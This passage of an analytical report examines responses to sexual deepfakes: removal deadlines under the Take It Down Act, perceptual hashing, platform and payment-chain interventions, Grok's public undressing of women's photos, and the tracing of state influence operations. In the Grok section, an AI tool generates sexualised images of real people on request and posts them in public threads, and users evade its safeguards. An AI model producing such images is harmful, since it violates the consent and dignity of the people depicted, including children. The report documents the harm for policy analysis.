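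The definition of "intimate" is a more practical problem. The Act borrows it from an earlier federal law, under which an image must show exposed intimate body parts, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. Many sexualised fakes show none of these. Of the Grok conversations that *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* classed as abusive, 54.1% included a request to put the person in a sexualised outfit and 42.2% a request to remove clothing or increase nudity; some included both. A girl whose classmates make a fake of her in a bikini probably has no claim under the Act, though she may have one if the fake shows her in a see-through dress.

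Under the Act, a reasonable person must be unable to distinguish a digital forgery from an authentic picture. If a court applied that test to removal requests, the law might not cover an image with "FAKE" stamped across it.

#### Where 48 hours is too long, or irrelevant

Thirty classmates in a group chat can all see an intimate deepfake within minutes. The FTC's guidance lists messages among the places where intimate images appear, so the takedown duty applies to chats on covered apps. But the company can't search an end-to-end encrypted chat for copies, and any of the classmates may already have saved one.

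Some sites ignore removal requests. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined how several deepfake sites handle them. One has no formal removal process and, as far as they could tell, honours neither copyright notices nor Take It Down requests. Its domain and hosting records point to Belize and show several registrars and frequently changing technical providers. Another site generally seems to comply, but only after the material has been posted. A removal deadline helps with the second site, but it helps with the first only if someone can reach its operators or the companies that keep it online.

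### Fingerprints and copies

Taking down one post doesn't remove copies elsewhere. Equality Now and the Sexual Violence Prevention Association interviewed survivors of online sexual abuse in the United States, and all of them had suffered repeated reposting. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes reporting each copy separately as slow and retraumatising. Reporting copies also doesn't help someone who has received a threat and doesn't know where the image will appear.

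StopNCII, a free service for adults that Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline runs, uses hash matching instead. According to the FTC's advice for victims, it works like this:

1. The victim selects the image on her own phone or computer.
2. StopNCII creates a digital fingerprint of the image.
3. The service sends the fingerprint, but not the image, to the platforms that take part.
4. Those platforms look for matches and block the image.

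How much this catches depends on the type of fingerprint. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash tolerates small differences. PDQ, which Facebook developed, shrinks a picture to a grey thumbnail and breaks its pattern of light and dark into 256 components. It then writes a string with a 1 for each component above the median and a 0 for each below. To compare two pictures, a computer counts the positions where their strings differ. Copies of the same file differ at none, and unrelated pictures differ at about 128. The platform picks a cut-off in between, often about 30, and treats anything below it as a match.

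Saving a picture at lower quality might change five or ten of the 256 digits, so the copy still matches. Mirroring, rotating or tightly cropping it moves the light and dark areas and can change far more digits than the cut-off allows. A higher cut-off would catch more altered copies but also flag more unrelated pictures.

Fingerprint matching misses newly generated images for a different reason. The fingerprint describes a picture's layout but doesn't identify who is in it. If someone puts the same profile photo through a nudification tool again and gets a different pose, the new picture has a new fingerprint. In the Grok study, nine users accounted for 309 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, and blocking any one of those images would not have stopped them from requesting the next. Face recognition might catch new fakes of the same person, but a platform would have to scan the faces in everyone's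 pictures.

Hash matching also suits real photos better than deepfakes because a victim needs a copy of the image to fingerprint it. A woman whose former partner threatens to publish a photo she once sent him often still has it and can fingerprint it in advance, but she can't do that with a deepfake she has never seen.

The fingerprints also carry a privacy risk. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks* cites interviews and other research in which people who share intimate images worried that someone could link a fingerprint back to them. The paper also shows that generative AI can reconstruct an approximation of an image from its perceptual hash at low cost. Someone who stole a list of fingerprints might therefore learn more from it than its users expect. This is a reason to protect the lists carefully, although a picture that is already circulating is a more pressing danger to the victim.

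The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American child-protection organisation, runs a separate service for images of people under 18. It shares the name Take It Down with the Act, but it is older and uses image fingerprints rather than legal demands. The FTC suggests that platforms share the fingerprints of images they have removed with this service for minors and with StopNCII for adults. The Act doesn't require platforms to join either service, so a victim who has registered an image still has to report it directly to any non-participating site that shows it.

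### Search engines

Google and Bing accept requests to remove intimate images, including fakes, from their search results. This is the best option when a site won't answer. Someone who searches for the victim's name, such as an employer or a new boyfriend, may then never come across the image, even though it is still on a server in another country.

Delisting leaves the page online, so people who already have the link can still open it, and the victim may have to file again as copies turn up at new addresses. Both companies have agreed to use StopNCII's fingerprints in search, which should spare victims some of the repeat filing where the copies are close enough to match. The 48-hour deadline may not apply to search engines. They mainly point to other people's pages, so it isn't clear that they count as forums for user-generated content under the Act.

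### Complaining to the regulator

If a platform misses the deadline, the victim can report it to the FTC. Under the agency's instructions, one complaint can list up to five images on the same platform, and she can leave out duplicates. She states where the images are and what happened when she asked the platform to remove them, and she can choose how much to reveal about herself. She can also report a platform that has no working request process.

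A complaint may lead to a penalty, but the FTC can't delete the picture. The Act's removal section gives the victim no right to sue the platform. A 2022 federal law lets people sue whoever disclosed their intimate images, but the Congressional Research Service says it is unsettled whether that law covers deepfakes.

The FTC (2026) began enforcement on 19 May, a week after its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, reminded 15 large companies of the deadline by letter, including Alphabet, Meta, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X. On 20 May it sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, because they appeared to have no process for removal requests. In the template for those warnings, the FTC states that they are not a formal finding of a violation, asks each company to get in touch within 48 hours with a plan to comply, and mentions penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. A removal process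 at a nudification site helps with images the site displays, but not with images that customers get from it and post elsewhere.

The agency was still encouraging victims to come forward in September, when it published a consumer alert on how to report a platform that doesn't take down intimate images. In October the FTC announced that it had sued the operator of a "sextortion relief" service for misleading people into thinking it would identify their blackmailers and end the threats. A court temporarily halted the business. The case concerned deceptive marketing rather than a platform's failure to remove images, but it is a useful warning to victims, who can make reports and register fingerprints without paying anyone.

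Letters and lawsuits are a poor measure of whether the deadline works. It would be better to know how many requests platforms receive, how many they grant and how long they take, but the Act doesn't require platforms or the FTC to publish these figures. Repeating the 2024 experiment on X would be an inexpensive and fairly decisive test. If X now removed most of 25 images within two days of their being reported for nudity, the legal duty would probably be the reason.

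### Removal duties in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 focuses on platforms' systems more than on individual requests. Platforms must have procedures for swiftly removing illegal content once they know about it, and sharing intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, is among the offences they must prioritise. Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. In February 2026 the British government announced plans to add a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images shared without consent.

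The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to accept notices about illegal content and decide on them promptly and carefully, but sets no fixed deadline. Unlike the American law, it entitles the person who posted the material to an explanation and, on larger platforms, to an appeal. The European Commission can also investigate the biggest platforms for failing to control risks across their whole service. It opened such a case against X in early 2026 over Grok's sexualised images, as *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* notes. A separate EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to provide for the prompt removal of intimate deepfakes.

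American victims therefore have the firmest deadline for the removal of an image. European victims may wait longer, but the regulator can act against the feature that keeps producing the images, and someone whose post is wrongly removed can appeal.

### The dispute over wrongful removal

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that intimate images shared without consent do serious harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 20 other groups also object to how Congress wrote it, according to All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19*. They worry that people will use the takedown process to remove lawful pictures they dislike, and that platforms will comply.

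The Act's text gives them some support. To convict someone of publishing an intimate image of an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that what the image depicts is not a matter of public concern and that the person shown had not voluntarily exposed it in public or commercially. The removal section contains neither condition. A politician could ask a platform to remove a newsworthy nude photo, and a jealous former partner could falsely claim to represent an adult performer to have the performer's images removed. Copyright law has protections against this sort of abuse that the Act lacks.

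| | Copyright notice | Take It Down request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | Prompt, with no set number of hours | 48 hours |
| Sworn statement | Sender swears to be authorised to act for the owner | None |
| Poster's right to contest | Yes, through a counter-notice | None in the Act |
| Liability for false notices | Damages for knowing misrepresentation | None in the Act |

The incentives also favour removal. Suppose a platform thinks there is a 5% chance that a request is valid. If it keeps the image up and faces the maximum penalty whenever it is wrong, its expected cost is 5% of $53,088, or about $2,650. If it removes the image in good faith, the Act shields it from liability even if the image turns out to be lawful, so few companies would pay a moderator to review the request carefully.

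This calculation overstates the pressure somewhat. The penalty is a maximum, the FTC would first have to find out and bring a case, and the Act punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply". The Act also protects good-faith removal only when the facts make the unlawful publication apparent, which gives platforms a reason to look at a request before acting on it. How closely they must look is, according to ZwillGen, perhaps the most significant unanswered question about the Act. More checking would stop more false requests, but it would also recreate the slow and suspicious process that the 13 victims described.

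Supporters of the law can also point out that leaving up an intimate deepfake can do more harm than wrongly removing a legitimate picture. Someone whose nude picture is wrongly removed from a website suffers a real injury, but can usually post it again later. A deepfake that stays up for another week may reach the victim's family or spread too widely to be removed. This argument is strong for private individuals but weaker for adult performers, artists and sex educators, who may depend on nude images for their living and could face false requests repeatedly.

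Platforms could challenge the duty in court under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, or claim immunity under Section 230, the law that shields them from many lawsuits over their users' posts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent. But those laws had no comparable removal process and punished the people who published the images, so the rulings offer little guidance on cases where a platform deletes a lawful picture on request.

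Some victims' advocates share free-speech campaigners' concerns about the removal process. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims of image-based abuse, had long wanted such abuse to be a federal crime. It welcomed the Act's criminal provisions but criticised the removal process as open to misuse. President Trump gave critics another reason for concern in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

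Adding an appeal would answer much of the objection without lengthening the deadline. The copyright appeal process would be a bad model, because the platform can restore the material after about two weeks unless the complainant goes to court, which few victims could afford. A better rule would keep the image down while a person reviews the appeal, and penalise people who knowingly send false requests. The delay would do little harm to most people who post nude pictures, but it could do a great deal if the same process covered political recordings. A candidate could then have a genuine, damaging recording removed two days before an election and lose the appeal only after the vote.

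## Acting against nudification tools, hosting sites and offenders

Removing an intimate deepfake doesn't stop anyone from making another. Whoever made it probably still has the victim's photo and a cheap nudification tool. Regulators, companies and prosecutors therefore also go after the tools, the sites that show the images, and the people who make and share them. Most tools rely on ordinary businesses such as web hosts and card companies, so there are many places to intervene, but when one tool or site is shut down, the abuse often moves to another.

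### The supply chain behind a nudification tool

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses more than a hundred sources to map the technology behind intimate deepfakes. The map has 11 parts, which the table groups into nine.

| Link | What it contributes | Possible action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Examples from which a model learns to generate naked bodies | Filter out sexual images before training |
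| AI models | The ability to generate the image | Build in safeguards before release |
| Apps, websites and chatbots | Easy access for people without technical skill | Ban the tool or require it to refuse |
| Developer platforms | Storage for models and code | Remove models that imitate real people |
| Hosting, domain and sign-in companies | The services that keep a site running | Withdraw service |
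| App stores, search engines and advertising | Customers | Delist the tool and reject its adverts |
| Forums | Advice, requests and recommendations | Moderate or close them |
| Payment companies | Income for the operators | Refuse to process payments |
| Social media and pornography sites | An audience for the images | Remove images and suspend accounts |

Developers can filter training data, but Ding and colleagues note that some models could still generate sexual images of children. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Users have adapted openly available models into almost 35,000 variants for making deepfakes, most of them sexual, and shared the variants on developer platforms.

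In spring 2025 a large model-sharing platform banned models that imitate real people. The news site 404 Media found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to a rival platform. The ban did make some models harder to find. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) quotes a forum user who complained in July 2025 that they couldn't find models of two celebrities.

Hosting is more concentrated. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudification websites by the publication *Indicator*, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. These three companies could therefore disrupt most of the sites at once, although the operators could look for less careful suppliers. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, to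 stop serving sellers of nudification tools.

App stores bring nudification tools to customers who might never visit a specialist forum. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos or put them in minimal clothing. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, though some presumably wanted them for other features. Google and Apple removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

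Medeiros and colleagues studied how people learn about nudification tools by analysing 282,154 comments on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. On 4chan, experienced users taught others to run models on their own computers. On Reddit, people promoted commercial apps, often because the apps gave them free credits for recruiting customers. Two-thirds of the Reddit users who mentioned an app also posted a referral link. When one popular app changed its terms to let it cancel those credits, mentions of it fell sharply. That suggests the promotion depended on the reward, but it doesn't show that fewer people used the app.

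Removing posts that teach people to make deepfakes may also reduce abuse. Of 71 named 4chan users who went from other roles to posting deepfakes, 40 had previously interacted with someone who gave technical help. Posts offering such help made up only 1.3% of the total, so moderators could target them without dealing with everything else. But people who already want to make deepfakes are the most likely to seek help, and some of the 40 would have learned anyway.

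Displacement probably varies by offender. A committed forum member will follow a banned model to another site, but a 14-year-old who finds an undressing app through an Instagram advert might never have looked for one without the advert. Removing adverts and app store listings could therefore prevent some cases in schools even if forum activity stays the same, though nobody seems to have tested this.

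### Grok and the one-step deepfake

To share an intimate deepfake, a person used to have to find a tool, upload a photo of the victim, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere else. Each step took effort, and the person had time to reconsider before posting the picture. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, by Nicolò Fontana and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology, describes how Grok merged these steps after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added image editing in December 2025. A user could reply to a woman's photo on X and ask Grok to change her clothes. Grok then posted the result in the same public thread, where she and her followers could see it.

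The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced the best-known estimate of what followed. Over 11 days from 29 December, Grok posted about 4.6 million images on X. The group took a random sample of 20,000, used an AI model to identify sexualised images, and checked by hand those that seemed to show children. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which implies that Grok posted roughly 3 million sexualised images. The group estimated that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children.

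The sample was large enough for the first figure to be precise. The second rests on only about 100 images, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. More seriously, the group counted images of people in swimwear as "sexualised" and didn't examine the requests behind the images. The 3 million therefore include images of invented people and images that users wanted of themselves, so the figure can't be read as a count of victims.

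X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, but journalists found that people could still edit images for free on Grok's own website and app. On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its app store, according to an NBC report that Ding and colleagues cite.

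The Delft researchers collected their data after both restrictions, from 19 February to 27 March. They repeatedly sampled Grok's most recent public replies and gathered about 2 million conversations, including 50,041 with a Grok-made image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse. One researcher reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526 in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one. These made up 3.05% of the conversations with a retrievable image, or 2.94% after leaving out the 57 users who presented themselves as the person in the picture.

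The campaign group's 65% covers any sexualised image, while the Delft study's 3% covers only explicit requests concerning real people, so the difference doesn't show how much X's restrictions reduced the problem. The Delft researchers had no earlier data of their own, so they can't say whether abuse rose or fell. But they found cases throughout the five weeks, which shows that the restrictions left large gaps.

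About 86% of the abusive conversations targeted one person, and 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The AI model labelled 25.1% as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities, 22.7% as private individuals and 5.3% as politicians. But only 52% of these role labels were correct in a sample checked by two researchers, mostly because the model confused private individuals with content creators. The gender labels were 99.5% accurate.

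The abuse was also concentrated among repeat users. Of the 839 people responsible, the 170 who made more than one abusive request accounted for 56.2% of the cases. Even if X had suspended each of these 170 after their first abusive request, and none had opened a new account, it would have prevented only about 690 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%.

### The British and European cases against X

Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January 2026, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case in mid-October. In September, it also warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

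The European Commission's case under the Digital Services Act concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. On 3 December, almost a year after the images began to spread, Vergnolle (2026) still treated the outcome as undecided in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The same law lets researchers request public data from large platforms to study such risks. The Delft team applied in late 2025, but X refused, so the team used research accounts, which probably broke the platform's rules.

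The EU has already fined X €120 million in a separate case. The fine was for X's blue checkmarks, which regulators considered deceptive, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). That investigation took two years, and X is now asking an EU court to annul the decision, with support from the US government. A similar timetable for Grok would mean a decision in 2028 and an appeal after that. A large fine might persuade other companies to test their image tools before release, but it would come too late to help the people in the images.

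### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

Reddit's ban on its deepfakes forum in 2018 led to the launch of MrDeepfakes a week later. MrDeepfakes became the largest forum dedicated to sexual deepfakes, with more than 650,000 users. It hosted videos, gave technical advice and let people commission fakes. It shut down on 5 May 2025, saying that it had lost data and that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, but nobody has confirmed that this prompted the provider to withdraw.

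*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* examines whether the two events reduced activity elsewhere. Cuevas and Ribeiro collected 48 weeks of data, from November 2024 to September 2025, on three forums that carry sexual material. Site A has a section for deepfakes, mostly of well-known people. On site B, users choose their own tags, such as "AI-generated" or "Fakes". The third forum is a 4chan board where users request sexual images. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the board, 86.1% asked for an intimate deepfake, and users often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

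#### The synthetic control method

A simple comparison of posts before and after May 2025 would be misleading, because a forum might have grown anyway. Cuevas and Ribeiro therefore estimated what would have happened without the two events, using other sections of the same forum. If *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on are the weekly posts in those sections, the estimate for the deepfake section is

*Ŷ* = *w*₁*X*₁ + *w*₂*X*₂ + … + *w*ⱼ*X*ⱼ

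The weights, *w*, can't be negative and must add up to one. A computer calculates them so that the weighted average, *Ŷ*, matches the deepfake section's real activity before the events as closely as possible. This average is the "synthetic control", and the estimated effect is the difference between it and the real number of posts after the events.

Suppose the best match is 70% of one section and 30% of another. If those sections later have 1,000 and 2,000 posts in a week, the method predicts 1,300 posts about deepfakes. If there are actually 1,900, the estimated effect is 600 extra posts.

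To test whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the events had targeted it. They then ranked all the sections by how much worse the match became after the events. If the deepfake section ranks first out of 27, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 27, or 0.037.

| Forum and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | Probability by chance |
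| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
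| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

#### How much the increases prove

Activity rose on all three forums, and the researchers found no evidence that any of them was taking deepfakes down. The 4chan result looks the most dramatic but has the weakest statistical support, because with only ten sections to rank, the p-value can't fall below 0.1, however large the increase. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, so its traffic was still recovering when the House voted.

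On site A, the increase began in mid-March, before either event. The researchers reran the analysis from 16 March, a British deadline for platforms to assess illegal content, and found a similar gap of 762.7 posts a week. Users may have been anticipating new laws, but the closure of MrDeepfakes can't explain an increase that started seven weeks earlier. On site B, some people may have switched tags, since posts about celebrities fell while AI-generated ones rose.

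Better AI tools could also have increased posts about deepfakes without affecting most other sections, and the method would count that increase as an effect of the two events. Cuevas and Ribeiro write that the Act's passage "caused" some of the increases, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

The size of the increase also suggests that displacement wasn't the only cause. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Site A alone gained more than five times as many. The comparison is rough, because MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end and the sites may count posts differently. But if it is even approximately right, former MrDeepfakes users could account for only part of the growth. The study didn't follow individual users, so it can't show how many moved.

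The data end on 30 September 2025, almost eight months before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour removal duty, so the study can't show whether that duty works. It does show that passing a law and losing the largest site were not enough to reduce activity on these three forums. Closing MrDeepfakes could still have helped some victims, because it took old videos offline and not every user will have reposted them.

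### Laws against the tools

Most American laws on intimate deepfakes target individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws from 44 states in May 2026 and found only five that explicitly dealt with technology companies. Two of these covered the platforms where images appear. The others differed in how they might apply to a chatbot like Grok. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make such material, so it would apply to a dedicated undressing app but probably not to a general image editor. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider of any image tool that someone has used to make a sexual deepfake, if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards.

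Minnesota went further that month. Its law bars anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a photo of an identifiable person, which means adding a realistic intimate body part that the original didn't show. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. According to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), the state Senate passed the bill unanimously and only one House member didn't support it.

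xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban restricts speech because of its content and covers too much. The definition gives that argument some force, because it doesn't mention consent and could cover an adult who wants a fake nude of herself. In other respects the definition is narrow. Like the Take It Down Act, it probably wouldn't cover a fake of a classmate in a bikini.

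| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 31 July | A federal judge refuses xAI's request for an emergency order |
| 1 August | The law takes effect |
| August | The US Justice Department files in support of xAI |
| 4 September | The judge refuses to suspend the law while the case continues |
| 2 October | An appeals court suspends it |

Judge Donovan Frank ruled mainly on practical grounds. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that xAI had waited almost three months after the law's signing and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. Frank also found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The appeals court's one-sentence order gave no reasons, so neither ruling settles whether such a ban violates the First Amendment. The federal government has intervened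 on xAI's side, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. xAI says that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against undressing real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). If those protections work, the ban should place little burden on the company.

The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. It is part of the AI Act, which allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for companies that break a prohibition. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs such additional rules or should enforce the ones it has. A ban has one practical advantage, which is that it can apply directly to undressing apps with relatively few users, whereas the Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on very large platforms.

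The British government announced in December 2025 that it would make creating or supplying nudification tools a crime. Britain and the EU will have trouble enforcing their bans against anonymous operators abroad. Even so, a ban gives app stores, web hosts and payment companies a clear reason to refuse service, since they no longer have to decide whether a tool is acceptable.

### Prosecuting and suing offenders

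The Take It Down Act's criminal offence took effect on 19 May 2025, a year before the removal duty. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly published it online without consent, and either meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. The Act also criminalises threatening to publish a deepfake, but it doesn't cover people who request deepfakes, teach others to make them, or make them and keep them private.

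England and Wales have a broader set of offences. Sharing an intimate deepfake, or threatening to, has been a crime since January 2024. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. Police can therefore act before the image spreads, if they learn it exists.

In April 2026, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act when he pleaded guilty to publishing deepfakes. He also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children. Prosecutors could have charged him with serious crimes without the new law, so it is hard to tell from his case how they will treat someone who posts a single fake of a former girlfriend.

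Offenders may also underestimate the risk. Medeiros and colleagues paraphrase a forum exchange from October 2025 in which one user asked whether the new American law had led to any arrests and another answered that it hadn't. Some experienced users gave US law as a reason for moving to private messaging groups, where they evidently kept sharing images.

Regulators can sometimes use civil penalties, which don't require proof beyond reasonable doubt. In September 2025, in a case brought by Australia's online safety regulator, the country's Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting sexual deepfakes of several prominent women on MrDeepfakes. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in 2024, and by mid-2025 ten of them had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. That is good evidence that a lawsuit can close a site, but it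 doesn't show whether the customers went elsewhere.

Victims can bring their own claims, but many can't afford a lawyer and many offenders couldn't pay damages. A company with money is a more promising defendant. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images of her that Grok had generated. xAI blames the users, and MPR News reports that the company has begun suing people it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of others. Both can be responsible, since the user chooses the victim and the company decides what its tool will produce.

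Ordinary courts are better suited to deepfake abuse than to state propaganda when police can reach the offender, for example by seizing a classmate's phone. Police can rarely question a foreign intelligence officer, and an anonymous stranger abroad is similarly hard to reach.

### Offenders who are children

Medeiros and colleagues cite reports of deepfake incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 victims, and these are only the cases that became public. Laws against sexual images of children can treat a pupil who makes one the same as an adult who collects them. In Britain, a judge sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in 2024 for crimes that included using AI to turn photos of real children into abuse images for paying customers. He had also encouraged others to rape children. A boy who makes one picture to impress his friends has done something seriously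 wrong, but he needs a different response from an offender like Nelson.

Boys in the town of Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make nude images of girls they knew and shared them on WhatsApp. In July 2024, a youth court in Badajoz convicted 15 children of creating child abuse images and of offences against the girls' moral integrity. It gave each of them a year's probation and ordered classes on equality and the responsible use of technology. Spanish courts can't try children under 14, so social services dealt with the younger children involved.

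The court recognised that the girls were victims of a crime without sending the boys to prison. It is unknown whether the sentence prevents further abuse, because no study seems to have compared young offenders who received classes, punishment or both. Classes may do little to change a boy who wanted to humiliate a particular girl, and if the school does nothing else, she may reasonably feel that nobody took the abuse seriously.

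Delays in reporting deepfakes can make the harm much worse. A private school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, received an anonymous tip about nude deepfakes in November 2023 but didn't report it to the police. Prosecutors eventually charged two boys over images of 60 girls, some of whom might have been spared by a prompt report.

A school's first priorities should be to stop the sharing, report the images to the police or child protection services, and support the victim. If the victim and the pupil who made the image need to be kept apart, the one who made it should change classes. Prosecution in a youth court makes most sense for threats, blackmail, repeated abuse or selling images. A first offender who deletes the picture and cooperates could instead be required to attend a course, and prosecuted if he does it again. Pupils who only forwarded the image should also face some consequence, because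 without them far fewer people would have seen it.

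## Detecting an influence operation and attributing it to a state

A platform can remove an intimate deepfake without knowing who made it, because the picture itself is the abuse. State propaganda is harder to recognise from its content alone. A post calling a senator corrupt may come from an angry voter, a rival's campaign or a foreign intelligence service, and the wording can be the same in all three cases. Investigators have to look at the accounts that posted it and how it spread to find out which it is.

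### Actors, behaviour and content

Camille François, then a researcher at the network analysis company Graphika, separated these questions in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019). In her framework, the actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign, and anyone directing or paying them. Behaviour covers the techniques that make a campaign look bigger or more genuine than it is, such as fake accounts and bought shares. Content is what people see in the posts. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (2025) applies the same framework to the effects of AI on influence operations.

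The content of a false item is often a poor guide to who is behind it. Between March and October 2026, James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was the target of at least four false or fabricated items. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an advert from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which an AI-generated Talarico speaks to a camera. In September, Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* listed him among the Democrats whom fake accounts were accusing of corruption and misconduct. In October, the conservative influencer Nick Sortor posted audio as proof that Talarico had been in a psychiatric hospital in Ohio. The story collapsed within hours, according to Saul's *The Viral Talarico Rumor That Fell Apart in Hours* (2026). A video of a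 supposed former pupil appeared about a week later.

| Date (2026) | What people saw | How it spread | Who was behind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | AI-generated video of Talarico | As a campaign advert | The Republican Party's Senate committee |
| September | Videos accusing Democrats of corruption and misconduct | Through fake or repurposed accounts | A Russia-aligned operation, according to Graphika |
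| Mid-October | Audio about a stay in a psychiatric hospital | An influencer posted it under his own name, and hundreds of accounts repeated it | The influencer, with no proof of wider coordination |
| 20 October | AI-generated video of a "former pupil" accusing Talarico of sexual assault | Through an account impersonating a real man, then bots and large political accounts | A Russian operation, according to several research groups |

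The party committee released the first item as its own advert, while whoever ran the October account pretended to be somebody else. An investigator who looked only at the files would miss this difference and probably group the first and last items together, since both are deepfakes of a real person talking to a camera.

Behaviour also gives a platform grounds to act. If its rules ban fake accounts, a moderator can close one that accuses a senator of corruption without deciding whether the accusation is true. But coordination alone is normal in politics. Campaign volunteers and fan clubs openly post the same words at the same time, so investigators have to look for deception about who is speaking or how many people agree.

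### Following a suspicious post

Most investigations start with one odd item, such as a tip from a reader or a video that a fact-checker can't confirm. Like the victim of an intimate deepfake, the investigator first needs to save the item, with its web address and the time, before someone complains and the platform deletes it.

The investigator then searches for earlier copies and sorts them by time. The earliest visible copy isn't always the original. DisinfoWatch, a Canadian project that tracks disinformation, traced a fabricated clip from November 2025 to an X account with a large audience and found further copies on Telegram. That showed where many people first saw the clip, but it may have begun elsewhere.

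The next step is to check whether the accounts are working together. USC Viterbi's *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2024) explains one method. The researchers took 17.8 million posts on X from May to July 2024 and mapped which accounts shared similar links. They then read the posts of accounts that formed tight clusters. Fifteen accounts had biographies containing the same sentence and links to the same YouTube channel. The method works best with unusual links, because thousands of strangers may share the same newspaper article on the same morning.

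Investigators can also check when a website's domain name was first registered, since these records are public. Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, examined a campaign from October 2025 that used a copy of an estate agent's website. Its *AI Risk Management Platform Uncovers Russian Influence Operation* reports that the copy's domain name was registered six days before the campaign started, so whoever registered it cannot have been someone who merely saw the rumour and joined in.

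Finally, the investigator compares the new material with known operations. Reused accounts, websites or video files are better evidence of a link than similar stories, because anyone who has read about an old operation's stories can imitate them.

These steps support different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The item is fake | A denial from the person shown, contradictory records, forensic analysis |
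| The accounts are coordinated | Unusual shared links, matching profiles, repeated posting at the same moments |
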